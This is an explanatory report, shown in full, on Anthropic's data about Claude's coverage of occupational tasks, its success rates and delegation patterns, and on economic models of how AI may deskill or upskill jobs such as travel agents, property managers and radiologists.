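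The tasks left to travel agents, ticketing and payment, are simple, and software has long handled much of the work. O*NET says agents issue tickets through a computer linked to the carrier, and 31% of travel agents in its survey called their job highly automated. Claude's use in chat did not extend to these tasks, probably because a chat window usually had no access to the necessary accounts rather than because the tasks were too difficult.

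That barrier is falling because AI agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases for their users became more common during 2026. Goldman noted that Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that works with the files on a user's computer, in the same week as the January report. McCrory told her that Claude could increasingly "take actions on your behalf". An agent with access to a traveller's email and payment card could buy the ticket as well as plan the trip. Anthropic's June report describes the documents, explanations, apps and other things people get from Claude, but gives no figures for bookings or purchases.

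If payment were also covered, ticketing would be the only one of the travel agent's four scored tasks left, and the average would be 12.0 years, slightly above the 11.75 in the original exercise but below the 12.6 at the start. If ticketing were covered too, none of the four would remain. The exercise would then show very little about whether travel agents' work was becoming easier or harder, and the question would be whether customers still wanted an agent.

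Some customers may be willing to pay a travel agent to take responsibility for a booking and answer the phone when it goes wrong, because mistakes in travel are expensive. In O*NET's survey, 78% of travel agents said that being exact or accurate was extremely important in their work, and 37% said the consequences of an error were very serious.

Businesses had already begun to give Claude clerical work before the new agents arrived. Office and administrative tasks, which in Anthropic's examples include processing invoices, sorting email and booking appointments, rose by three percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13% of the API sample. Including API use in the task-removal exercise would probably add more low-scoring tasks to those counted as covered, making the overall deskilling effect smaller. The June report found that Claude's newest users bring tasks from lower-paid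 work, which points in the same direction.

For property managers, the spread of AI to more clerical work would strengthen the original result, since it would remove more of their least demanding tasks. Specialised software, which a count of Claude.ai conversations leaves out, was already doing some of this work before Anthropic's exercise. Domus' *In the United States, AI now manages millions of properties* (2024) cites a New York Times report on chatbots that answer tenants' questions, deal with complaints and remind them to pay the rent. One supplier, EliseAI, served the owners of about 2.5 million American apartments.

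Such software could eventually reach the harder tasks as well. PwC's *Emerging Trends*, a real estate report, mentions AI for price modelling, which resembles the rent reviews among the covered tasks, and for leasing and investment recommendations, which call for more judgement. PwC found that AI was changing jobs more often than replacing employees, and that adoption was limited at most firms but heavy at a few large ones. O*NET lists the same 27 tasks for managers at large and small firms, but a manager at one of those large firms may already spend most of the week on loans, contracts and board meetings while one at a small firm still takes every tenant's call.

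## How well Claude does the harder tasks and how much is handed over

A task can count as covered even if Claude often fails at it or the user does most of the work. In its January report, Anthropic therefore also estimated how much time Claude saves, how often it succeeds, and how much of the work people leave to it. These estimates are for November 2025 and mostly for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More capable models have since superseded it.

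### Time saved and success

Claude saved proportionally more time on harder tasks. Anthropic measures this as a speedup, the time a person would need alone divided by the time needed with Claude. On Claude.ai, Anthropic found a 9-fold speedup for tasks whose prompts take 12 years of schooling to understand, and a 12-fold speedup at 16 years, the level of a college degree. Speedups were higher on the API at every level of schooling.

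These years are based on the wording of prompts, so they are not the same as the schooling scores from the task-removal exercise. A difficult task that people describe in plain words would count as easy.

Claude's success rate fell slightly as tasks required more schooling, from 70% on tasks below high-school level, such as answering basic questions about products, to 66% on college-level tasks, such as developing a plan for an analysis. After Anthropic discounted the speedups by the success rates, they were still larger for the harder tasks.

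That result depends on how much time is lost when Claude fails. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and whenever Claude fails, the person has to start again alone. At college level, the attempt with Claude would take 50 minutes, and 34% of attempts would fail and require another ten hours, for an average of about four and a quarter hours. At high-school level, assuming a 70% success rate, the average would be just over four hours. The speedup would be about 2.4-fold in both cases, so it would no longer be larger for the harder task. People can often keep part of a failed attempt, so the real difference probably lies between this calculation and Anthropic's.

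The length of a task mattered more than its schooling level, at least in the API sample. Claude's success rate there fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks that would take more than five hours, and it passed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai it fell much more slowly, and Anthropic's trend line reaches 50% only at about 19 hours. Some of Claude's success on long tasks in chat is due to the user, who can split a task into steps and correct Claude along the way, which isn't possible within a single API record.

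Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect it to fail, the success rates in Anthropic's data overstate what it could do across a whole job. The rates may also understate improvement between models, because users who trust a better model may bring it harder problems and fail just as often. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead gives every model the same set of software tasks. On that test, Sonnet 4.5 reached 50% success at two hours, and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 reached it at about five hours.

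Claude itself estimated both the times and the successes. METR compared Claude's time estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. It did this in a pilot in which Anthropic let three outside groups study aggregated data on Claude use. The correlation supports the ranking of tasks by length more than the size of the speedups, because if Claude doubled every estimate of the time a person needs alone, the correlation would stay the same but every speedup would double.

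Success is harder to check, because a conversation usually ends before anyone knows whether the advice worked. If Claude overlooks its own mistakes more often in difficult work, the true drop in success is larger than four percentage points.

### Newer models and newer users

By February 2026, the average Claude.ai conversation had become slightly simpler. Prompts took slightly less schooling to understand, and Claude's estimate of how long a person would need to do the work alone fell by about two minutes. Anthropic attributes the change to a broader group of users, who asked more about topics such as sports results and the weather, and to programmers moving their work to the API. Anthropic doesn't suggest that people had stopped trusting Claude with difficult work.

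Users tended to choose a stronger model for better-paid work. On Claude.ai, they used Opus, which was then Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks. Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points in the API sample for each additional $10 in the hourly wage associated with a task. This makes success rates harder to compare across tasks, because if the hardest tasks go to the best model, Claude's overall success rate will fall less as tasks get harder than any single model's would.

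Users' experience mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks, and 4 points when it also adjusted for the model, country and type of use. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, but people who got poor results may also have left before reaching six months.

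People gave more valuable work to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other computer work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while data analysis and writing grew. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. These estimates are rough, but they moved in the opposite direction from the average value of tasks on Claude.ai, the chat product. The Claude.ai average can therefore fall while people hand more valuable work to Claude elsewhere.

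### How much people hand over

In data from November 2025, Anthropic found essentially no relationship between the schooling a task requires and the share of automation on either Claude.ai or the API. That share would have risen with schooling if people had handed over their most demanding tasks whole and kept the simple ones. College-level tasks were common in the sample, but people were no more likely to delegate them than to delegate easier ones.

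Automation also differs from autonomy, which is Anthropic's rating, from 1 to 5, of how much Claude decides for itself. Someone who asks for a French translation of a paragraph hands over the whole task but leaves Claude few decisions. On Claude.ai, people gave Claude slightly more autonomy in more complex work. Autonomy was lower in the API sample than on Claude.ai at every level of complexity.

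Conversations about better-paid work have more turns, and Claude produces more in each one. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations with those matched to the lowest-paid third, weighting occupations by use. Users in the top group took 1.53 times as many turns, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn. Anthropic takes this to suggest that Claude is assisting these workers more than replacing them. The number of turns is weak evidence of that, since a user who asks ten times for the same mistake to be fixed would appear more collaborative than one who gives careful instructions once.

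As part of the same pilot that METR joined, researchers at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab looked more directly at who was in charge in Claude conversations from April and May 2026. In nearly three-quarters of them, people set the direction, and they usually adapted Claude's output before using it. But in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Anthropic reports that this was most common when people wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions.

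The product people use also affects how much they delegate. Anthropic's June report put autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users choose Opus more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations with Sonnet. A writer could therefore delegate far more of the same article to the same model by switching products.

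Even in Claude Code, people made about 70% of an average session's planning decisions, such as which approach to take and when the work was finished. They made only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

*Who Delegates to AI?* compared O*NET's task statements with about 888,000 GitHub files of instructions that people had written in advance for AI agents. The files matched an occupation's tasks more closely as wages rose among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but less closely as wages rose among those that require a master's degree or more. The best-paid work in the second group may be difficult to specify in advance, or professionals with more control over their work may choose not to turn it into a routine. The files come mainly from technically sophisticated early adopters, so they can't show how much a typical doctor or lawyer delegates. But they give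 little support to the idea that the best-paid experts are the first to hand over their work.

### Experts who can check the work

One argument Anthropic raises against its own deskilling result is that experts could become more valuable as judges of Claude's work, because Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks. A fall in success from 70% to 66% is too small to support this argument strongly. The longer API tasks support it better, because Claude fails at more than half of them, which leaves many failures for experts to catch. Better models could reduce both the fall in success and the failure rate. The argument would then depend on whether expertise still improves the result when Claude does most of the work.

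In Claude Code, sessions appear to go better when the user understands the task well. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's understanding of the task and whether the session succeeded. Novices achieved success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, this success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Claude also took 12 actions in response to a typical expert's prompt, compared with five for a novice's.

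Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. This suggests that a competent worker can supervise Claude nearly as well as a leading specialist, which is less encouraging for people whose pay depends on being the best in their field. Understanding the problem also mattered more than knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can now get it written without being a programmer.

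The link between expertise and success may be partly an artefact, because Claude infers both from the same transcript. A user whose session goes smoothly may look more expert than one who keeps running into errors. Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, values and users, but this doesn't remove the problem.

Scientists' use of ChatGPT is separate evidence that people check difficult work more. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. They found that the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request required more expertise, even within the same kind of task.

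However, experts have limited time to check Claude's work. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. As agents produce more, an expert's value may depend increasingly on knowing which parts to read.

### Effective AI coverage

To calculate effective AI coverage, Anthropic weights Claude's success rate at each task by the time workers spend on it. If tᵢ is the share of working time that task i takes up and sᵢ is Claude's success rate, with zero for tasks that Claude does not cover, then

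effective AI coverage = Σᵢ tᵢ × sᵢ

Data entry keyers have some of the highest effective coverage, although Claude covers only two of their nine tasks. One of the two, reading data from source documents and entering it, takes up more of their time than any other task, and Claude usually does it successfully. Anthropic's text gives no exact percentage, but as an invented example, if the two tasks filled 70% of the day and Claude succeeded at them 80% of the time, effective coverage would be 56%, compared with task coverage of 22%.

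Effective coverage is lower than task coverage for microbiologists because laboratory research fills so much of their day. If the covered half of their tasks took up 30% of their time and Claude succeeded at two-thirds of them, effective coverage would be 20%. Anthropic adds in its summary of the report that teachers and software developers are also less affected than their task coverage suggests.

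Effective coverage does not measure time saved, because a task that Claude always completes counts in full even if a person still has to write the instructions and check the answer.

Anthropic's more recent *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions. A Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), dates the sessions to August and September 2026. The 20% of research tasks that AI should be best at had a share of Claude use two to four times their share of research time. Scientists hardly used Claude for the bottom 20%, which includes most physical work. Claude therefore probably still couldn't do microbiologists' laboratory work almost a year after the January report's sample.

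The study also suggests that Claude doesn't always take the hardest work. Scientists used it mainly for data analysis and writing, and much less for generating ideas and collecting data, which they ranked as most important in a survey. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that they used AI most where it already performed well, not on the problems they called hardest. Data analysis may take more schooling than most work in the economy and still be one of the easier parts of a scientist's job.

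### What radiologists hand over

Radiologists have high effective coverage because Claude covers what Anthropic considers their two largest tasks, interpreting diagnostic images and preparing reports. This fits Goldman's suggestion that AI might raise their skills if radiologists remain responsible for the diagnosis and use AI to reach it faster. If AI takes over the diagnosis, radiologists gain time for patients but lose the work that most distinguishes them from other doctors.

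Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans and that "the most highly technical part of the job has gone away", leaving them to talk patients through the results. Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty* collected the replies. Ben White, a neuroradiologist in Dallas, wrote that the technical part of the job had not meaningfully changed. Maxim Saksonov, a radiologist in Thailand, said AI had added another layer to an already complex workflow.

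Answers from British hospitals support the radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports results from a 2025 census of the clinical directors of all UK radiology departments.

| Use of AI | Share of UK radiology departments, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Any use | 75% |
| Identifying features of interest on scans | 58% |
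| Staff scheduling | 13% |
| Managing referrals and appointments | 12% |
| Drafting reports | 11% |

In most departments, then, AI points out features on a scan that a radiologist still reads, and few departments let it draft the report. The College concludes that AI is not yet reducing radiologists' overall workload. Only 24% of departments that use it to draft reports said it reduced the workload, and that was the highest figure for any use in radiology. In the United States, GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* describes similarly limited help, such as deciding which scans to read first, improving image quality and summarising reports.

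Anthropic's high figure for radiologists may also rest on a wrong estimate of how they spend their day. Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that they spend a minority of their time on diagnosis and the rest on other activities, such as talking to patients and colleagues. If diagnosis took 40% of the day, even perfect success at it could add at most 40 percentage points to effective coverage. The same article explains why success in a chat window or on a benchmark may not carry over to a hospital. Most tools recognise only abnormalities that are common in their training data, and regulators and insurers have been reluctant to approve or pay for systems that work without a radiologist.

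Claude.ai conversations also don't show that the people asking about scans were radiologists. Patients may upload their own scans, just as travellers plan their own trips. Claude can also rate its reading of a scan as successful without having the confirmed diagnosis.

Radiologists may hand over more of the first reading as the tools improve, but someone would still have to catch the errors. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that even an AI system more reliable than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that a person would not. The time saved depends on whether checking the AI's work is quicker than doing it oneself. In the College's census, 76% of the centres that use AI to outline tumours and organs before radiotherapy report a lower workload, even though cancer doctors still check the outlines. An oncologist can correct an outline without redrawing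 it, but a radiologist alerted to one spot on a scan still has to examine the rest.

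## Economic theory of what happens to the work that remains

When AI takes over part of a job, the worker's later pay depends partly on how many other people could do the rest. Autor and Thompson built a formal model of this. In January 2026, Anthropic drew on their model to suggest how pay and employment might change for travel agents, technical writers and property managers. Other economists make different assumptions, some of which lead to the opposite forecast for the same job.

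### The expertise model

Autor and Thompson place every worker and every skilled task on a single scale from 0 to 1, with equal numbers of workers at each level. A worker can do any task at or below her own level and none above it. An occupation consists of all the skilled tasks up to some maximum level, plus generic tasks that almost any adult can do, such as greeting customers or boxing light items. Because these tasks come as a bundle, a worker must be able to do every one that machines don't do, or she produces nothing in that occupation.

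Machines begin with the easiest of the skilled tasks and move on to harder ones. Once they can do a task, nobody needs the expertise for it any more. Autor and Thompson assume that machines never take over the generic tasks.

In an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.6, the 40% of workers at or above that level qualify at first. If machines advance from 0.2 to 0.4, they take over some of the easier skilled tasks, but the hardest one remains and the same 40% qualify. When machines reach 0.6, only generic tasks are left, and everyone qualifies.

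Pay follows from this. In the model, the wage in an occupation is

w = (1 − α) × R / L

where α is the share of its tasks that machines do, R is its revenue and L is the number of people working in it. Automation raises α, which lowers the wage because more of the revenue goes to the owners of the machines. But it also raises R, because each worker now produces more. Autor and Thompson assume that the machines are productive enough, and customers responsive enough to lower prices, for the gain in revenue to outweigh the loss. As long as L stays the same, automation therefore raises pay. When the last skilled task goes, newcomers arrive, L jumps, and pay drops to the level of other unskilled work.

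Suppose 100 workers do 80% of an occupation's tasks and receive 80% of its $10 million in revenue, or $80,000 each. Machines then take over more of the tasks, and the workers' share of both tasks and revenue falls to 60%. If the remaining work still keeps outsiders out and revenue grows to $15 million, the workers earn $90,000 each. If outsiders can now enter, the workforce doubles and revenue grows to $20 million, each worker earns $60,000.

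The model therefore predicts that an occupation that loses its expert tasks will pay less and employ more people, while one that loses its inexpert tasks will pay more and employ fewer. These changes are relative to other occupations, so pay that rises more slowly than elsewhere counts as a fall. Autor and Thompson liken a change in required expertise to a shift in labour supply, which moves pay and employment in opposite directions, whereas a shift in demand moves them in the same direction.

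In the formal model, an occupation that loses its easier tasks keeps the same number of workers, because the hardest task determines who can enter and that task remains. Its employment falls only relative to occupations that have just opened to more workers. In their data analysis, Autor and Thompson use the average expertise of an occupation's tasks instead of the maximum, and they treat a rise in the average as a higher barrier to entry. This may be realistic, since someone who could manage one difficult reconciliation a week might not cope with a job that consists of them, but the formal model doesn't include that effect.

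### Clerks, proofreaders and taxi drivers

The accounting and inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's paper fit both predictions. Autor and Thompson's lecture slides add proofreaders, who resemble the accounting clerks, and taxi drivers, who resemble the inventory clerks.

| Occupation | Change in US employment, 1980–2018 | Change in real hourly wage, 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | −31% | +39% |
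| Proofreaders | −60% | +44% |
| Inventory clerks | +175% | −13% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | +249% | +16% |
| Other occupations | +49% | +20% |

Inventory clerks earned 9% more than accounting clerks in 1980 but 32% less by 2018. Computers had left inventory clerks with counting and stocking, which almost any applicant could do, and accounting clerks with reconciliations, which fewer applicants could do.

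Taxi drivers' wages rose, but by less than wages elsewhere. Navigation software had made it unnecessary for drivers to know a city's streets. Ride-hailing apps also made it easier to find passengers, which probably explains some of the growth in the number of drivers.

Demand could also explain part of what happened to the clerks. Autor and Thompson assume that when an occupation's work becomes cheaper, customers buy enough more of it to keep up demand for the workers. They acknowledge that accounting may have been different. A company whose books are in order has little reason to buy more bookkeeping when the price falls, so employers may have needed fewer clerks. Demand explains the inventory clerks less well, because growth in warehousing could account for the additional jobs but by itself should have raised pay.

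Higher average pay also doesn't mean that the accounting clerks of 1980 got a raise. Employers may have kept the most capable clerks and recruited better-qualified ones. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who does a job from changes in what the same people earn. Their results suggested that both mattered, but the results weren't precise enough to show how much each contributed. Four occupations are too few to establish a general rule, but Autor and Thompson tested their predictions on 303 occupations.

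### Anthropic's three occupations

Anthropic applied the model to its own examples, assuming that schooling scores can stand in for expertise. Technical writers and travel agents lose the tasks that require more schooling in the task-removal exercise, so their wages might fall and their employment might rise. Property managers might specialise in complex negotiations and earn more, but there might be fewer of them.

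Years of schooling are a poor measure of a job's expertise in Autor and Thompson's data. They score each task by how rare and specialised the words in its description are. In 1980, jobs held by people without a high-school diploma scored on average only half a standard deviation below jobs held by people with postgraduate degrees.

Among technical writers' tasks, Anthropic scores drawing sketches far below analysing developments in a field, but many people with doctorates can't draw a clear diagram of a gearbox. If employers still need someone who can, the job keeps one of its barriers to entry, and the predicted influx of less expert writers may not happen.

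Autor and Thompson's measure is also unreliable for property managers. Among managers and executives, occupations with higher expertise scores pay slightly less, which Autor and Thompson attribute to vague task descriptions such as "prepare plans". A description of meeting with a board would use equally ordinary words, so the task would probably get a low score even if few people could do it well. Repeating Anthropic's exercise with these scores might not even classify property managers as upskilled.

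The model also depends on the hardest task that remains, while Anthropic compares averages. Among the four travel agent tasks with published scores, the hardest requires 13.5 years of education before the removal and 12.0 after it. That would open the job to people who had only finished high school. But if agents must still be able to rearrange a trip after a cancelled flight, a task not among O*NET's eight, the education required may hardly have changed.

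In Autor and Thompson's model, automation also makes an occupation's output cheaper, so customers buy more of it. If most people who plan trips with Claude are travellers, demand for travel agents falls instead, and both their pay and their number could decline. Even if travel agents used Claude themselves, they would have less work per trip. Autor and Thompson found that occupations tended to shrink when they lost tasks, which counteracts the employment growth that easier entry would bring.

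In a footnote, Anthropic cites some historical evidence that pay and employment fall together. Webb (2020) found that both fell in occupations after technologies for automating their tasks appeared in patents, as would happen if demand fell. In Webb's account, the effect depends on how much of a job a technology can do, not whether it takes the harder or the easier part, so the finding is bad news for both travel agents and property managers.

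The two findings are compatible if automation changes both the demand for an occupation and the supply of people who can do it. An occupation that loses expert tasks may attract newcomers while employers need fewer workers. Pay then falls for both reasons, and the number of jobs depends on which effect is larger. In an occupation that loses inexpert tasks, employment is likely to fall, and pay could rise or fall. So Anthropic's predictions of lower pay for technical writers and travel agents and fewer jobs for property managers are easier to defend than its predictions of more jobs for technical writers and travel agents and higher pay for property managers.

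### Bottlenecks and freed time

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), whose work Anthropic cites, are more optimistic about the tasks that remain, and their reasoning also doesn't depend on how expert those tasks are. They argue that a task machines can't do becomes a bottleneck and increases in value as everything around it speeds up. Partial automation can therefore raise workers' income, at least until machines do the whole job.

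Suppose a job has two parts that take an hour each, and every customer needs both. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the worker can serve a customer in 66 minutes instead of 120. The second part now takes up 91% of her day. Even if the first part took no time, she could only serve twice as many customers as she did before AI, so anything that makes the second part faster or better has become more valuable.

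Anthropic tested how much such bottlenecks could limit productivity. It estimated that Claude could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, assuming that tasks are moderately easy to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. This elasticity measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, where slow tasks hold back the rest, the estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. At 1.5, where workers can concentrate on the tasks that AI speeds up most, it rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

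Whether workers benefit from a bottleneck depends on how many people can do the task. If all bookings in a travel agency have to wait for someone to take the payment, that step is valuable, but the agency has little reason to pay well for it because almost anyone can do it. An employer has more reason to pay an experienced property manager well if nobody else can secure a bank loan. Gans and Goldfarb explain why the remaining work could become more valuable, and Autor and Thompson explain when the worker keeps some of that value.

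Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, focus on how workers use the time that automation frees. They find that two measures summarise an occupation's exposure to AI within a firm. Higher average exposure across its tasks lowers demand for the workers, while greater concentration of that exposure in a few tasks raises demand.

If a job has four equally important tasks, its average exposure to AI is 25% whether AI can do a quarter of every task or all of one task and none of the rest. In the second case, though, the worker can move her time to the three tasks AI can't do. Hampole and colleagues contrast a basic customer-service chatbot, which affects most of a job, with software that files expense reports, which frees people for the rest of their work.

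They estimated both effects from data on US firms between 2010 and 2023. When an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised the share by about 7.5%. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people, so the overall effect on employment was small. Most of this period was before generative AI, which can help with a much wider range of tasks and may therefore leave exposure less concentrated.

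Hampole and colleagues assume that all workers in an occupation are equally able to do any of its tasks, so they don't examine whether the remaining tasks keep other people from entering the occupation. They also assume that spending more time on the remaining tasks is worth something, which fits property managers better than travel agents. A property manager can spend a free afternoon looking for a cheaper loan, but a travel agent can't usefully spend it taking payments unless more customers come in.

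### Winners and losers in the same job

These accounts all predict what will happen to an occupation as a whole. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, argue that this can be a poor guide to what will happen to its workers. They replace the single ranking of expertise with a separate skill level for each worker in each kind of task.

In their example, AI automates the processing of legal documents. A lawyer who was exceptionally good at this loses her advantage, while a colleague who is better with clients can spend more of the day with them. In Autor and Thompson's model, the two lawyers would have the same output and pay as each other both before and after the automation, because all workers who qualify for an occupation are equally productive in it.

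To estimate how many people are in each position, Freund and Mann needed to know how skilled workers are at tasks they may never have done for a living. They grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each category. They then inferred people's skills from their careers in a long-running US survey. For instance, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, they can infer how well she codes from her pay as an engineer, and then how well she writes from her pay as an economist, since that job combines coding with writing.

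Freund and Mann expect language models to mainly automate information processing, which is common in office and administrative jobs. People who chose those jobs because they were good at processing information tend to leave for their next-best option and earn less. Those who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating colleagues stay and earn more. The largest gains go to newcomers who had avoided office jobs because they were bad at the tasks that AI now does. The average wage in the most exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people now work in them.

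The 2025 version holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so it leaves out the effect of lower prices on wages. In a 2026 revision of the same title, Freund and Mann let prices adjust. In the revised model, moderate exposure to AI helps workers on average and high exposure harms them, though the effects vary widely within each occupation. Social skills also become more valuable and analytical skills less so.

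A property manager who got her job because her books were always in order could lose out even if the average pay of property managers rises. Conversely, a travel agent who was never good at planning trips but whom customers like and trust might do well, even though Anthropic counts the occupation as deskilled.

### Tasks that become easier

The task-removal exercise and Autor and Thompson's model both assume that either a person or a machine does each task, but people often work on a task together with Claude. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) add a third possibility they call simplification, in which a person still does the task but needs less skill to do it.

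Their model separates three effects that a new technology can have on a task. Automation gives the task to a machine, and augmentation makes everyone who does it more productive. Simplification lowers the skill it requires, which helps less skilled workers most. For example, if Claude suggests a sensible route and catches mistakes in the timetable, a new travel agent may be able to plan a trip that only an experienced one could plan before.

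Althoff and Reichardt had language models rate how far AI could automate, augment or simplify each task. They combined the ratings with a model of how people choose occupations and learn at work, then projected the results for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24%. Automation and augmentation account for most of the increase in average wages, while simplification accounts for most of the fall in inequality.

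These gains depend heavily on who adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt include adoption costs, which are highest for less skilled workers, the wage ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%.

In their projections, the occupations that gain the most jobs are often those whose relative pay falls the most. Autor and Thompson predict the same pattern for occupations that lose expert tasks, but here it can occur without an occupation losing any tasks. An occupation can therefore become easier to enter even if the task-removal exercise shows no change in it.

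Simplification could also reverse the outlook for property managers. In Anthropic's exercise, they gain because they still secure loans and negotiate contracts. But if Claude can explain a lender's terms and suggest a counter-offer, less experienced people may be able to handle those negotiations too. Managers would keep their hardest tasks but face more competition for them. Their advantage would last longer where the other side wants to deal with someone it knows and trusts, because Claude's advice doesn't create that trust.

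### How novices learn

Losing its routine work may still harm an occupation later. Beginners do much of that work and learn the rest of the job from the experienced people around them. Autor and Thompson leave this out because they assume a fixed supply of expertise.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models how each generation of workers learns from the one before. In the model, everyone starts as a novice, doing routine tasks for an expert, and later becomes an expert. Novices learn tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people can't fully put into words, such as when a standard financial model is wrong to use. They learn it by working with an expert, and in the model they end up exactly as skilled as that expert.

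Ide shows that automation can leave the next generation less skilled by changing who teaches whom. This can happen even without the effects people usually worry about, which are novices losing practice and entry-level jobs disappearing. Suppose there are as many experts as novices, and each expert who runs a project needs four novices. The best quarter of experts then employ all the novices. If machines take over enough routine work that each project needs only three, the best quarter employ only three-quarters of the novices. The rest work for and learn from experts who weren't good enough to run a project before.

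Everyone still has a job. Output rises at first because machines are more productive than novices at routine tasks and more experts are running projects. But a quarter of the novices now learn from weaker mentors, and later pass on what they learned to their own novices. This can slow growth, and the loss to future generations can exceed the immediate gain.

Novices would want to pay for training with a better mentor, since it would raise their later earnings. But most have no savings, and they can't borrow the money because a bank can't take know-how as collateral. They can only offer their work in exchange, by accepting low wages or long hours, and automation makes that work less valuable to the mentor.

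Automation can also increase the number of novices that experts train. If it reduces the time an expert spends supervising each project, she may be able to run more projects. An expert who goes from one project with four novices to two projects with three each trains six people instead of four, and good practice spreads faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of good training places better than a gain, because employment has been weaker for junior workers in exposed occupations. But that evidence doesn't track individual novices from one mentor to another, so it can't confirm the mechanism.

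In property management, an assistant who keeps the sales records and checks rents works alongside the manager who negotiates with lenders. If Claude keeps the records, a good manager may hire fewer assistants, and some of the people she would have hired might start at a firm where nobody negotiates well. How much they lose depends on whether they would have learned from the manager or only from the records, and on whether she finds other work for them that keeps them alongside her.

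Occupations that become easier also have a training problem, but for a different reason. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, people build skills by doing tasks that are somewhat beyond them. When AI lowers the skill that a task requires, they learn less from doing it, and learning raises their pay less. Average skill falls, which offsets part of AI's contribution to growth. Experiments on learning with AI test whether individuals show this effect.

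For property managers, slower training could prolong the rise in pay that Anthropic suggests. Higher pay would normally draw more people into the occupation, and competition would bring pay back down as they became good at it. If fewer newcomers could learn from the best managers, they would take longer to become as good, and established managers would benefit from the shortage in the meantime.

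## Evidence from wages, employment and job advertisements

Autor and Thompson tested their predictions on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, as computers took over many office tasks. Relative to other occupations, pay fell in those that lost expert tasks and rose in those that lost inexpert tasks, while employment moved in the opposite direction. Evidence on generative AI covers only the years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. So far it fits Autor and Thompson's predictions about pay better than those about employment.

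### Measuring expertise by the words in a job description

Autor and Thompson wanted a measure of expertise that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of a task, so they used the vocabulary of official job descriptions. People use a specialised word when it saves a long explanation and they expect others to know it. Two economists can say "elasticity" to each other, but they would have to explain the idea to a stranger. Job descriptions are for jobseekers and careers advisers, so they mostly avoid jargon. If the description of an electrician's work still mentions "conduits", the word was probably hard to avoid.

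In this measure, an expert word is both rare and concentrated in a few fields. "Pernicious" is rare, but writers on law, medicine and literature all use it, so it says little about anyone's training. Autor and Thompson took their word frequencies from a guide for educators, which covers about 140,000 words in 60,000 samples of school and college reading. The guide gives each word an index

SFI = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

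where U is the word's frequency, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. A difference of ten points means that one word is ten times as common as another. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtract the index from 100, so that a higher number means more expertise. They then average the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation.

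The measure makes some obvious mistakes. "Mop" looks like an expert word because it rarely appears in the reading samples. Autor and Thompson reduced such errors with a list of 3,000 words that American ten-year-olds know. The opposite error, in which scientific work looks less expert because it is described in plain words, is harder to correct. Physicists, for example, devise procedures for testing materials, a description that uses only ordinary words.

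Even so, an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 18% more in 1980 and about 36% more in 2018. When Autor and Thompson compared occupations of the same broad type whose workers had similar education, the differences shrank to about 7% and 13%.

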